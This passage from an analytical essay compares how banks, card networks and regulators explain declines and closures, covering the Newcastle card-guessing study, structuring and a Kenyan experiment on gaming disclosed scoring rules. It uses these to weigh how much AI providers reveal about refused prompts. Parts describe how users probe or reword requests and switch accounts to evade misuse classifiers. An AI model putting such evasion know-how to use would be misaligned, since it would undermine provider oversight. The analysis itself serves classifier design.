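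By July 2007 an answer would no longer have endangered an investigation, so HSBC was free to explain, but it had no obligation to. In June 2007 SOCA had told Shah's solicitors that it had not been conducting a criminal investigation into him or his wife. But the Metropolitan Police had been conducting one, and the judge called SOCA's statement misleading, though not necessarily inaccurate.

Shah learned far more by suing. The Court of Appeal held in 2011 that a bank in HSBC's position has to disclose enough to prove that it actually had a suspicion when it made the report. *Suspicious Minds* (2011), by the law firm Clifford Chance, records that HSBC had handed over internal memoranda with the employees' names removed, and that one of the judges thought this was more than it had to do. During the trial, Shah's lawyers also obtained the police file, which included a March 2007 report in which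 an officer had found insufficient grounds to pursue the main remaining line of enquiry further. The published judgment names the agency and gives the dates of all four reports. Shah got much of what he had asked for in 2006, but only after years of litigation, and he lost the case. The judge found that HSBC's silence had not caused his losses and that the Zimbabwean authorities had suspicions of their own.

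British courts allow some claims of this kind to go to trial. HSBC froze two accounts belonging to a company called Kopp after what the bank calls a "safeguard review", and the High Court refused to decide the resulting dispute without a trial, according to Lewis Silkin's *High Court refuses summary judgment where bank account frozen without notice* (2024).

The joint statement allows American banks to discuss the facts behind a suspicion, so an American bank could have told Shah one of the things he most wanted to know. HSBC's reporting officer thought that disclosing the information Shah wanted would have been "tantamount to admitting" that there was a report, and the judge accepted his evidence. Under the American approach, a bank may state the facts even if the customer can infer from them that there was a report.

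### Closures, complaints and mistakes

The number of British customers in this position has grown quickly. The FCA published these totals for banks and building societies in response to a freedom of information request.

| | 2019/20 | 2024/25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer relationships ended for financial crime reasons | 256,176 | 473,556 | +85% |
| Customer relationships refused for financial crime reasons | 385,602 | 1,076,895 | +179% |
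| Staff reports of suspicion within the bank | 924,014 | 1,684,712 | +82% |
| Reports sent to the National Crime Agency | 469,190 | 620,872 | +32% |

Closures have grown much faster than reports to the authorities. The figures do not show how far the two overlap, since a bank can report a customer and keep the account open, or close the account without reporting anyone. In 2024/25, banks passed on about 37% of the suspicions staff raised internally. The percentage may be low partly because several internal reports can lead to a single SAR, but many suspicions evidently went no further than the bank.

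The tenfold rise in closures reported in newspapers comes from a slightly narrower set of banks. For these banks, the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) gives 45,091 closures in 2016/17 and 453,230 in 2024/25. Banks were still setting up their systems in the first year, and the FCA warns that that year's figure may be unreliable. Measured from 2018/19, closures rose by a factor of about 2.4. The FCA does not routinely count the total number of closures for all reasons. There seem to be no comparable American figures.

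Few customers take their case to the ombudsman. It received 3,858 complaints about account closures in 2023/24, up from 2,281 three years earlier (House of Commons Treasury Committee, 2024). In the same year, banks and building societies ended 421,116 customer relationships because of financial crime alone, which means the ombudsman received less than one complaint for every 100 such closures. Complaints from businesses rose by 81% in one year.

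The ombudsman found for the customer in 36% of cases, compared with 27% or fewer in each of the previous three years. This suggests that outside review finds real faults, even though many banks had not explained their decisions to the customers. The 36% is not an error rate for closures, because people who complain may have stronger cases than people who do not, and the ombudsman can uphold a complaint because the bank gave too little notice, even if it was right to close the account. The figures also do not show how many accounts banks had to reopen.

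Many account closures are likely to be exempt from Britain's new duty to explain them. The Treasury Committee reported that the major banks had closed more than 140,000 business accounts. Using figures from eight banks, the Treasury estimated that on average about 64% of closures in 2023 were due to suspected crime, fraud or problems with customer checks. If the exceptions cover most of these, banks will mainly have to explain the least sensitive closures. It is also too early to measure the duty's effect, because a closure with full notice could not take effect before late July 2026. The Treasury did not include a formal review in the regulations.

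### Did banks use secrecy as an excuse?

American banks could legally have told customers more about suspicious transactions long before 2026. The joint statement traces the exclusion of underlying facts from report secrecy to existing regulations and cites a FinCEN rule of December 2010.

In Britain, many closures involve no secret report. Abby Thomas, the ombudsman's chief executive, attributed many of its cases to inactive accounts, incomplete information or the bank's commercial decisions, according to *Debanking complaints soar in wake of Farage fiasco*. Nigel Farage, the politician in the title, lost his account at the private bank Coutts, which had recorded a "reputational risk" in having him as a client and raised concerns about his political views. The FCA found no evidence in its reviews that banks were closing accounts because of customers' lawful political opinions, but said that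 poor records limited what it could conclude.

Those records are the best evidence against the banks. In its 2024 review, the FCA found banks citing "non-specific financial crime concerns", which could mean a general worry about a type of customer or about the cost of checking them. Many banks changed the recorded reason for some closures after reviewing the files by hand, and some had put a large share under "other". A few used "reputational risk" for unrelated problems, such as staff safety. A bank with records like these may give no reason because it does not know exactly why it closed the account.

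UK Finance, which represents the banks, says they close only a small proportion of accounts and do so after extensive investigation. *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down* (O'Donnell, 2026) reports this defence alongside a critic's reply that nobody believes all these customers are criminals. The critic is surely right, but banks can drop a customer on a suspicion they could never prove. Some of their silence may come from caution, since they face penalties for revealing a report and Supperstone told them to refuse a customer's request whenever answering might tip someone off. The evidence shows that banks explained less than they could have, but not how often they did so from fear of the law and how often for convenience.

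Banks can also argue that giving specific reasons helps criminals avoid detection. Supperstone came close to this argument when he objected that a duty to answer customers like Shah would force banks "regularly to reveal the factual basis of their suspicion". His main objection, though, was that a bank could seldom tell whether an answer would be tipping off. The argument about detection is plausible. If a bank tells a money launderer that it closed an account because money left within an hour of arriving, the launderer can wait longer next time.

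Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens, and officials have given it little weight. The American agencies do not list it among their reasons for keeping reports secret, and they let banks teach customers what known schemes look like. HM Treasury expects the British rules to cost banks and other payment firms £76.1 million over ten years. Its breakdown covers administrative work such as updating systems and includes nothing for additional crime.

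Customers who test a bank's controls also risk losing their accounts. A halving search like the one with the parcels ends in rejection about half the time, so a customer who used it to find a bank's limits could lose an account on every other attempt. Detailed reasons are more dangerous when the customer is a gang that controls dozens of accounts, because the explanation for one closure could help it keep the others open.

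### A report and a detection method need different protection

A vague closure letter hides both the existence of a report and the way a bank detects crime, so the two kinds of secrecy are easily confused. Suppose an American bank notices that a customer receives money from strangers and quickly sends it abroad. The table below lists statements the bank could make. The law forbids the one from which a criminal would learn least about the bank's controls. The detection rule in the last row is invented.

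| What the bank might say | American secrecy rule | What a criminal learns about the controls |
|---|---|---|
| "We reported you to the authorities on 3 May." | Forbids it | Almost nothing |
| "We are closing your account because of suspected fraud." | Allows it | Very little |
| "We are concerned about the $4,000 that you received and sent abroad on 1 May." | Allows it, even if the customer can deduce a report | Which behaviour attracted attention |
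| "We flag accounts that send on 80% of incoming money within 24 hours." | Does not apply, because the sentence is not about a report | The exact rule |

Disclosing a report endangers one investigation, so a bank can protect the report by keeping one fact secret until that investigation ends. In Shah's case the danger had passed by July 2007. Disclosing a detection rule helps anyone who hears about it for as long as the bank uses the rule, so protecting the rule means giving every customer less precise reasons indefinitely. Tipping-off law justifies only the secrecy about the report. A bank that also wants to hide its rule needs a separate argument that the rule would stop working if people knew it.

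The bank can still give its precise reasons to someone other than the customer. In *Bank account closures*, the Financial Ombudsman Service tells banks to give it a clear explanation, supporting evidence and any relevant internal policies, whether or not they have explained the closure to the customer. A dedicated team can assess sensitive concerns about financial crime. The ombudsman can order a bank to pay compensation or reopen the account, so a customer can win a case without learning the detection rule.

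An AI provider that blocks a request usually has not reported the user to anyone, so it can seldom justify a vague notice by saying it must keep a report secret. It does have to protect its detection method. The OpenAI user who appealed against a cyber abuse warning never learned which prompt had caused it. Naming the prompt would have been like naming the $4,000 transfer, because the user had written it and OpenAI could have named it without revealing a score or a threshold. But disclosure is riskier for an AI provider than for a bank, because a user who knows which prompt failed can reword it within seconds, while a bank customer may first have to find another bank.

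## Card payments: what a declined customer is told

A shopper whose card payment fails can try again within seconds, much as an AI user can reword a refused prompt. The shop usually cannot tell whether the shopper is the card's owner or a thief, so payment companies often give the shop a more precise reason for the decline than they want it to tell the shopper. The owner can ask the bank for more detail, because the bank can check the caller's identity.

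### How a decline reaches the customer

*Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?* (Ali, Arief and colleagues, 2017), a Newcastle University study, describes the parties to an online card payment. The customer types in the card details. The merchant chooses which details to ask for and sends them to a payment processor, such as Stripe, which forwards them to a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard. The network passes the request to the issuer, the bank that provided the card and holds the customer's account. The issuer approves or declines the payment, and its answer returns by the same route, typically within two seconds.

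When a card issuer declines a payment, it includes a code for the reason. For example, someone might try to pay through Stripe with a Visa card that its owner has reported stolen.

| Party | What it learns |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The owner's report and the history of the account |
| Visa | Code 43, "stolen card, pick up" |
| Stripe | The issuer's code, which it translates into its own code "stolen_card" |
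| Merchant | "stolen_card", with advice not to reveal it |
| Person paying | The payment failed, and the issuer can say more |

In this example the vague message does the owner no harm, since the owner already knows about the theft. It does more harm when the issuer only suspects fraud, because the person paying may well be the owner.

### How precise the codes must be

Visa (2024) requires issuers to send the decline code that "most accurately reflects the reason for the decline". The requirement dates from April 2021, according to Elavon's *Visa System Integrity Manual* (2021), a processor's guide for merchants. Visa groups the codes by what the merchant may do next.

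| Category | Examples | May the merchant try again? |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer will never approve | Lost card, stolen card, closed account | No |
| Issuer cannot approve now | Insufficient funds, suspected fraud | Yes, up to a limit |
| Details need checking | Expired card, wrong PIN, wrong security code | Yes, up to a limit |
| Generic | Any other reason | Yes, up to a limit |

In 2024 the limit was 15 attempts in 30 days, and it is now 20, according to *Visa Response Code Updates*, a guide from another processor, TabaPay. Visa allows retries after suspected fraud but not after a theft report, which makes sense because a suspicion may be wrong.

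Issuers may use a generic code only when no other code fits, and Visa charges them a fee based on how many generic codes they send. But a specific code is useful only if it is accurate. In October 2025 Visa began replacing one specific code, "transaction not permitted to cardholder", with the generic "do not honor" whenever an issuer sent it. The processor Checkout.com explains in *Changes to Visa response codes* (2026) that Visa reviews its codes to ensure they reflect what cardholders experience. This suggests that issuers had been using the specific code for declines it did not describe. Since 25 October 2026, only Visa may use that code.

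Mastercard puts more weight on advice about what to do next. It sorts many declined online payments into three groups: "lifecycle", "policy" and "fraud/security". Qualpay's *MasterCard's Decline Code Grouping and MAC* puts lost cards, stolen cards, wrong PINs and security violations in the last group. A separate advice code accompanies the group. TabaPay's *Mastercard Merchant Advice Code (MAC)* explains that after a "fraud/security" decline, one code means the merchant should check the card details and try again with authentication, in which the customer proves their identity. Another means the merchant should not retry. The advice to authenticate helps an honest customer complete the payment, but a thief who follows it has to pass a check designed to stop thieves.

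Standard codes also let a network supervise its issuers. Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) require credit card issuers to approve at least 70% of cash machine transactions and cap the share they may decline for particular reasons. For example, an issuer may decline at most 13% for a wrong PIN and 10% for insufficient funds. Mastercard could not enforce these caps if issuers declined without giving reasons.

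### What the merchant should keep to itself

Stripe publishes a list of its decline codes with advice on handling each one. For "fraudulent", "stolen_card", "lost_card" and "merchant_blacklist" (the payment matched the merchant's own block list), it advises merchants to show the customer the same message as for a generic decline.

Stripe does not explain this advice, but the reasons are easy to guess. A thief who learns that the owner has reported a card will throw it away and use another. Someone who learns they are on a block list can change the email address or card that put them there. The merchant might also accuse an innocent customer of theft based on a code it cannot check.

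For other codes, Stripe wants the customer to correct the problem by re-entering the card number, postcode or security code, or by using another card if the first has expired. Honest customers often need this help. Stripe's *A complete list of card decline codes* cites a study by Ethoca, a payment disputes company, in which customers' typing mistakes caused one in five declines. But telling a customer that the security code was wrong also helps a criminal who is guessing it, so Stripe's advice hides the card's details less well than it hides suspicions about the card.

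The generic message can also send customers to the wrong company. Stripe's standard advice is to contact the card issuer, which works if the issuer declined the payment. But the code "fraudulent" means that Stripe itself suspects fraud, and "generic_decline" also covers payments that Stripe's own screening blocked. In those cases the issuer may not know why the payment failed. Customers sent to the wrong company have no practical recourse, and the merchant could prevent this by naming the company that made the decision without giving its reason.

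### How criminals test stolen cards

Criminals who obtain lists of stolen card details often do not know which cards still work. They find out by attempting payments, a practice known as card testing. Any online checkout can serve as an oracle for this. Hiding the reason for a decline does not stop card testing, because an approval still shows that a card works.

Merchants have a legitimate need to check cards too, for example before starting a subscription. Mastercard generally bars them from doing this with a nominal charge that is not a real purchase. They can instead send a zero-amount request to ask the issuer whether the account is open and active. The issuer must answer accurately. If it declines such a request and then approves a payment on the same account at the same merchant within 24 hours, Mastercard considers the rule broken and may charge the issuer a fee. An issuer that gave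 false answers to confuse card testers would therefore break Mastercard's rule and also mislead honest merchants.

Testing can also supply missing details. Ali and colleagues consider a criminal who has a card number but neither the expiry date nor the three-digit security code. Cards are typically valid for up to 60 months, so there are 60 possible dates and about 1,000 possible codes. The number of attempts depends on whether the criminal has to guess both at once:

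both together: 60 × 1,000 = 60,000 attempts at most

one after the other: 60 + 1,000 = 1,060 attempts at most

Guessing one detail at a time reduces the maximum number of guesses by a factor of about 57. If a site asked for both details and told the customer which one was wrong, a criminal could guess them separately. With a generic message, the criminal would have to get both right together. But once only one detail is missing, a yes or no is enough to find it, and a vaguer message gives no further protection.

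### The Newcastle study

Ali and colleagues showed that criminals could work out each card detail separately, even when error messages didn't reveal which one was wrong, because merchants asked for different details. They selected 400 of the most visited commercial websites and could assess 389. They tested the attack on their own cards, including seven Visa cards.

| What the site checked | Sites | What guessing there could reveal |
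|---|---|---|
| Card number and expiry date | 26 | Expiry date |
| The same, plus security code | 291 | Security code |
| The same, plus address | 25 | Digits of the address |
| 3D Secure, in which the issuer checks the customer's identity | 47 | Nothing |

Of the 389 sites, 276 allowed between six and ten attempts, and only six set no limit. But each site counted only its own failures, so an attacker who reached the limit on one could continue on another. The researchers found the expiry date and security code of every Visa card they tested. They made more than 11,000 guesses at security codes without meeting any central limit.

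Each of these merchants could defend its choice, since asking for fewer details makes buying easier and asking for more looks safer. The weakness came from the combination of their different requirements, and a merchant that added a field could make it worse by giving attackers somewhere to guess that field.

Mastercard's network detected the attack after fewer than ten guesses, even when the researchers spread them over several sites. Visa's did not detect it, whichever bank had issued the card. Ali and colleagues conclude that a globally integrated network can connect attempts made at different merchants. They could not inspect either network, so they did not know whether Visa could modify its network to do the same.

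The researchers notified Visa and 36 of the 342 vulnerable sites. Four weeks later, 28 of the 36 had changed nothing. Two had begun asking for an address, which created another detail to guess. Two had added delays after repeated failures, and four had limited attempts by card number or IP address. One of these four, which was among the world's ten most visited sites, went from unlimited attempts to 100 per card in 24 hours. None of these changes could stop an attack spread over many other sites.

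### What has been fixed since

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Visa closed the gap, because its published rules leave out some details about the security of its network. Two years after the study, in the doctoral thesis *Does the online card payment system unwittingly facilitate fraud?*, Ali (2019) still judged the protection of online and phone payments inadequate.

According to TabaPay, Visa has reserved code 83 since 25 October 2026 for payments that it blocks because of fraud on its network, and no other code can override it. This shows that Visa's network itself intervenes against fraud, but not that Visa would now notice guesses spread over hundreds of merchants. No later study appears to have repeated the Newcastle test.

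The published limits on retries provide little reassurance, because they mainly restrain merchants that keep resubmitting failed payments. For instance, TabaPay's *Excessive Retry Rules* block a Mastercard payment once the card has been declined more than ten times in a day at one merchant. Guesses at other merchants do not count towards that limit.

The networks also charge for excessive retries. In April 2026 Visa raised its fee for many cross-region retries from 15 to 25 cents each, according to Checkout.com's *Changes to Visa system integrity fees* (2026). The fee falls on the merchant's side, so a criminal who tests cards at someone else's checkout pays nothing, but it can still help indirectly by giving merchants a reason to limit attempts. Anthropic's charge for refusals, by contrast, falls on the customer whose account sent the request.

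### Counting attempts across merchants

Mastercard's success in the study did not depend on vaguer messages. If a network stops an attacker after ten guesses at a three-digit code, the attacker's chance of success is about 1%, however clearly each merchant reports the failures.

The protection is weaker for cards as a group. An attacker who made ten guesses on each of 1,000 cards would still expect to find about ten codes, so a network also has to look for patterns across cards. When Mastercard detects fraud in a range of card numbers, its rules let it act against the whole range, for example by declining requests that it answers on an issuer's behalf. This would also block honest customers whose cards fall in that range.

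AI providers are in a similar position to a card network. Each developer sees only the requests from one application, while the provider can count flags across all applications. But every guess at a card's security code must include the card number, so the network can group the guesses no matter who sends them. Requests that probe a misuse classifier don't have to share an identifier like this, so changing accounts or rephrasing can hide the connection between them.

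### Asking the real cardholder

3D Secure protected the 47 sites in the study because the issuer saw every attempt on a card, wherever it came from. If the number or value of payments looked unusual, the issuer could ask for a password. But merchants had a commercial reason to avoid the system. Ali and colleagues cite 2014 figures in which up to 43% of customers in the United States and 55% in China abandoned the purchase at the login screen.

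Processors can now reserve authentication for payments that need it. When an issuer declines a payment because it requires authentication, Stripe's checkout pages usually start the check automatically and let the customer try again. An honest customer loses a little time but can still buy the product.

The issuer can also contact the cardholder through a second channel, such as a text message or its app, to name the merchant and amount and ask whether they made the payment. This message can be specific because it goes to contact details the issuer already holds, while the person at the checkout sees only a decline. The method fails if a thief has taken over the cardholder's phone or persuades the cardholder to confirm the payment.

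Asking the cardholder also helps the bank measure its mistakes. If a customer confirms a payment that the bank stopped, the bank has found a false positive. If nobody asks, the customer may use another card, and the bank may never learn that it was wrong. That may be one reason there seems to be no sound public figure for how many genuine payments banks decline as suspected fraud. Ethoca's figure of one in five does not measure this, because it is a share of all declines and counts typing mistakes.

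In the card system, a provider can give someone more detail once they have proved who they are. An AI provider could likewise show a brief notice in the conversation and send a fuller explanation to the verified owner of the account. If someone else had been using the account, the owner could report it, just as a cardholder can report a payment they didn't make.

Proof of identity is less useful to an AI provider than to a bank, though. A bank mainly needs to know whether the cardholder authorised the payment, which the cardholder can confirm. When a verified user confirms having written a suspicious prompt, the AI provider still does not know what the user intends to do with the answer. It would also have to check the user's purpose before it could safely explain how to get a similar request through.

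## Published rules: the $10,000 cash report and a scoring experiment in Kenya

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. That threshold is public, so a customer who wants to avoid a report does not need to make test deposits to find it. The rule has still lasted more than 50 years, partly because Congress made deliberate avoidance a crime. Enforcing that law has cost many people money they had earned lawfully. In Kenya, three economists tested what happens when people learn a scoring rule and can adapt to it.

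### Adding up a day's cash

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, a bank files a currency transaction report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. Unlike a SAR, this report does not imply suspicion. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), explains the rules in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). The bank must add up a customer's cash transactions over a business day, so depositing $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 at another branch in the afternoon triggers a report.

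The $10,000 reporting rule is a simple form of stateful detection with a one-day memory, so a person can evade it by spreading deposits over several days. Someone with $100,000 could make 11 deposits of at most $9,900, each on a different day, and the bank would never have to file a currency report. Splitting deposits to avoid the report is called structuring, and it is illegal even if the money is lawful.

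To prove structuring, the government must show that someone split up transactions, knew that banks report cash above $10,000, and intended to avoid the report. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court also required proof that the person knew structuring was illegal. Waldemar Ratzlaf had tried to pay a gambling debt in cash. When the casino told him it would have to report the payment, he went to several banks and bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. Congress responded to the ruling by removing the word "willfully" from the offence. Since then, people can commit the crime without knowing that structuring is illegal, but only if they know about the report, so telling customers only the threshold can get them into trouble.

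### Evasion as evidence

Because the $10,000 threshold is public, evaders keep their deposits just below it, where banks and investigators know to look. A single deposit of $9,900 means little, but 11 in a row are hard to explain by chance. Banks can report such patterns confidentially in suspicious activity reports (SARs).

TIGTA examined the documents from 235 investigations in which the IRS had seized money for structuring. The documents show what investigators treated as evidence and what they overlooked.

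| What the documents contained | Share of investigations |
|---|---|
| Cash transactions between $9,000 and $10,000 | 89% |
| Transactions on consecutive days | 86% |
| Several transactions on the same day | 64% |
| Bank employees' accounts of what the customer knew | 40% |
| Same-day transactions that the bank had reported anyway, because together they exceeded $10,000 | 37% |
| Some transactions above $10,000 | 29% |
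| An interview with the owner before the seizure | 3% |

Bank employees supplied some of the best evidence. A teller might remember a customer who took back part of the cash on hearing that the deposit required a report. But customers who sometimes deposited more than $10,000 at once did not seem very worried about reports.

With a higher threshold, an evader needs fewer deposits to avoid a report. If it were $30,000, the person with $100,000 would need only four, and a bank looking for unusual patterns would have much less evidence.

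### Seizures from lawful businesses

The IRS could seize an account once a judge accepted that the pattern of transactions probably showed structuring. It could then keep the money through civil forfeiture, which does not require a criminal conviction. TIGTA took a random sample of 306 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had used civil forfeiture mainly because of structuring. It dropped five that did not fit the criteria and could not classify another 23.

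In 252 of the remaining 278 cases, or 91%, TIGTA found no evidence linking the money to any crime other than structuring. The IRS established tax violations in 21 of these. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case. Most of the owners ran businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations.

Some owners had good reasons for keeping their deposits small, such as an insurance policy that limited how much cash they could carry. Others said a bank employee had advised them to stay below $10,000, or that they wanted to avoid the paperwork. TIGTA reviewed records of 229 interviews and in 54 of them found reasonable explanations that agents could have checked. In 43 of those cases, it found no evidence that the IRS had considered the explanation. Agents conducted 210 of the 229 interviews after the seizure, so in those cases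 the judge had approved it without hearing the owner's side. In AUSTRAC's example, by contrast, the bank phoned Sammy about his deposits before deciding whether to report him.

The 91% can't be treated as the error rate of structuring as a warning sign, because investigators who found drug money may have seized it under money laundering laws instead, which would have kept those cases out of the sample. The lack of evidence also doesn't prove that every owner was honest. TIGTA thought many of the patterns might indicate tax avoidance, and 39 owners admitted they had wanted to keep their transactions from the government.

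Many of the owners had also broken the law as Congress wrote it. In 141 of the 229 interviews, they knew about the reporting requirement and admitted keeping transactions below $10,000. The IRS objected that the law applies even when the money has a legal source, and on that view these seizures were correct. But according to the IRS's own manual, the programme was meant to disrupt criminal enterprises, and by that standard most of the seizures were false positives. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 raise the same difficulty over what counts as a false positive, because they apparently leave out harmless requests that the company intends to block.

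Owners had little practical recourse. Only one of the 252 pursued her case to a judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawful money for structuring alone, unless the circumstances were exceptional. The number of investigations with civil seizures for structuring, whatever the source of the money, fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in fiscal 2015. The IRS later sent about 1,861 letters telling owners they could ask for their money back.

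The IRS could have reversed that policy later, so some members of Congress wanted to put the limit into law. They reintroduced the RESPECT Act in April 2017 (Money Laundering News, 2017), and Congress enacted its main provisions in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize property for structuring only if it has evidence that the money came from an illegal source or that the owner structured it to conceal another crime. Structuring itself remains illegal, so Congress still treats it as a reason to investigate.

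### The threshold in 2026

The threshold was still $10,000 in July 2026, when FinCEN's director said that senior Treasury officials might take steps to raise it (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). Leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) had complained in June that FinCEN's latest rule proposal did not change the reporting thresholds. A January draft of the committee's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) would raise the threshold to $30,000 and update it every five years. The committee sent the bill, *H.R. 1799* (2026), to the full House in March. A Senate bill, *S. 3017* (2025), proposes the same increase.

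Prices have risen roughly eightfold since 1970, so the fixed threshold now catches much smaller transactions than Congress intended. According to the law firm Orrick's (2026) summary of the committee's letter, banks filed about 21.5 million currency reports in 2025, and a 2024 government audit found that law enforcement accessed only 5.4% of such reports. At that rate, more than 20 million of the 2025 reports would go unread. A published rule can evidently survive evasion and still produce far more reports than anyone uses.

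FinCEN can also temporarily lower the threshold in particular places. From March to September 2026, money transfer companies and similar businesses in listed areas near the Mexican border had to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to PolicyRisk's *Border Cash Transactions Now Under Stricter Federal Watch*. An earlier order had set the threshold at $200. FinCEN raised it to reduce the burden on legitimate businesses, according to *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold*.

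### Paying Kenyans to fool an algorithm

Cash reporting does not show how accurate the rule would have been if the government had kept it secret. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured the difference in accuracy between secret and published rules in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi.

The experiment imitated lending apps, which decide how much to lend partly by how a customer uses the phone. Such apps keep their rules secret, but people sometimes work them out. Björkegren and colleagues cite a fraudster who studied one lender's decisions for several months using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so their app paid participants according to what it inferred about them, such as whether they had a high income.

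In the first part of the experiment, participants received either a flat payment or a reward for changing one habit, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. This showed how people normally used their phones and how easily they could change each habit. Participants could easily send more texts, for example, but found it harder to receive more.

Björkegren and colleagues then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, for a week in which the app predicted that they had a particular trait. They randomly varied whether participants saw the rule and whether the model behind it was designed to account for manipulation. People who did not see the rule learned only which trait was being predicted and how much they could earn. The others received the formula in plain language and a calculator that showed how their payment would change. One formula in the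 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) starts at 200 shillings, subtracts one for every ten texts sent and another for every ten texts sent or received in the evening, and adds five for every ten calls made. Nobody who had seen the rule for a trait later received the hidden version for the same trait.

### How a model can expect manipulation

The standard model chose the habits that best predicted each trait when nobody had a reason to change them. The alternative also considered how far people would move once the rule rewarded them. Suppose a rule pays β cents for each additional action, and changing a habit by d actions costs a person ½cd² in effort, where c measures how hard that habit is to change. The person gains most by choosing d to maximise

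βd − ½cd²

which gives d = β/c. People therefore change a habit more when the reward is large or the change is easy.

The standard rule for income deducted 0.395 cents for every text sent. The estimated value of c for sending texts was 0.035, so the model predicts that a typical person who knew the rule would send about 11 fewer texts a week. The alternative rule deducted only 0.107 cents per text, which lowers the predicted drop to about three texts. Calls were harder to manipulate, so the alternative rule kept most of the standard rule's reward for them.

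The designer could correct for the change if everyone sent exactly 11 fewer texts, but people differ in how easily they can change their habits. In this experiment, someone near the top of the range found it twice as easy as someone near the bottom. When the rule is disclosed, the score therefore reflects both the trait and the person's skill at gaming it.

### What disclosure did

Participants who saw the rule tended to adapt in the direction it rewarded. Across all the traits, about 75% of the estimated changes went that way, compared with 39% when the rule was hidden. The estimates for individual habits were imprecise, and only 17% of those for participants who saw the rule were both in the rewarded direction and statistically significant.

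The effect on accuracy was clearer. The table gives the typical gap between what a person received under the rule and what they should have received given their actual trait, with large errors weighted more heavily.

| Model | Error with the rule hidden | Error with the rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Built to expect manipulation | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, but switching at the same time to the model that expected manipulation limited the increase to 9.3%. Among disclosed rules, that model's error was 11% smaller, though the difference was not statistically significant for the income rule alone. Switching models thus removed more than half of the increase in error, but the most accurate option was still to use the better model and keep its rule hidden.

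Before disclosing anything, Björkegren and colleagues also used the first part of the experiment to predict how much disclosure would raise the error. They predicted a 9.8% increase for the better rule, close to the actual result. Their prediction for the standard rule was much too pessimistic, at $7.78 instead of $4.64. A designer could still use this method to decide whether a rule is ready to publish.

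The experiment probably understates how much accuracy a hidden rule loses over time. Its participants had a few weekly attempts at rules that kept changing, whereas the fraudster with 30 SIM cards had months to study one lender. It may also understate the danger of disclosure, since a $10 prize attracts less effort than a large fraud. A good misuse classifier also has much more accuracy to lose than the app, whose predictions were poor from the start. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment.

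Many companies respond to manipulation by retraining their models on the latest behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues show in a simulation that the error can then rise and fall in a cycle. The standard model predicted the training data almost perfectly, but its squared error rose to about 4,200 once people adapted. Retraining reduced it to about 1,500, and the next round returned it to 4,200, because each new model was fitted to the previous round's manipulation. A model designed to account for people's response had an error of about 7. They chose this example to show how badly retraining can fail. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining nearly matched the model designed for manipulation after about four rounds and then got worse.

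### When openness makes a rule more accurate

In the experiment, disclosure reduced accuracy, but theorists have found conditions under which it increases accuracy. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study people who have to guess at a hidden rule and try to game it anyway. They define the "price of opacity" as

price of opacity = error with the rule hidden − error with the rule disclosed

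where the classifier expects manipulation in both cases. They give a condition that guarantees a positive price, in which case the decision-maker should disclose the rule.

Keeping a pass mark secret can cause a lender to reject people it wants to accept. For example, a lender might want applicants whose true score is at least 50, when anyone can add up to ten points by tidying up their finances for a few weeks, so it sets the pass mark at 60. If it publishes that figure, everyone with a true score of 50 or more can reach it, and nobody else can. If it hides the figure and applicants assume that 50 is enough, people with true scores between 50 and 59 make no effort, and the lender wrongly rejects them all.

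The example assumes that qualified and unqualified applicants can add the same number of points. If some unqualified applicants could add 20, publishing the pass mark would let in people with true scores as low as 40. The assumption is doubtful for AI providers because attackers trying to get past a misuse classifier may well be more persistent than ordinary users. But innocent users who know nothing about the classifier resemble the qualified applicants who failed because they did not know they had to do anything.

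Secrecy can also be unfair if some people learn more about the rule than others. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes earlier work in which people see only the results of others like themselves, and this unequal information leads to unequal outcomes. Customers with well-informed friends, or with 30 SIM cards, can work out a hidden rule more easily than other customers.

A designer who expects manipulation may have to ignore some useful information. In a model by Ball (2025), the most accurate scoring rule gives some features less weight than seems warranted, to discourage people from distorting them, and gives others more weight so that scores are right on average. The Kenyan rule similarly reduced the deduction for texts. For an AI provider, this means relying less on features that users can easily change, such as particular words.

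Manipulation can even improve a rule's accuracy if the people who manipulate most are the ones the rule is meant to find. This applies to structuring to the extent that criminals have more reason than others to avoid a report. The IRS cases weaken that assumption, because many lawful businesses also kept their deposits small.

### Whether adapting removes the harm

All these results depend on what happens when people adapt. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the Kenya paper by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, excludes behaviour that changes the outcome itself. Its example is a student who "games" a test by studying and so learns the material. A school should be glad to publish that rule, because students who adapt to it become better students.

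Disclosing the rules lets people change their score without changing what the score is supposed to measure. A participant in Kenya can make more calls without earning more income, and a drug dealer can split cash into deposits under $10,000 even though the money is still illegal. The cash rule remains useful only because evaders have to spend days making deposits and leave records that identify them. Rewording a request to an AI model is much quicker and easier to disguise than splitting deposits.

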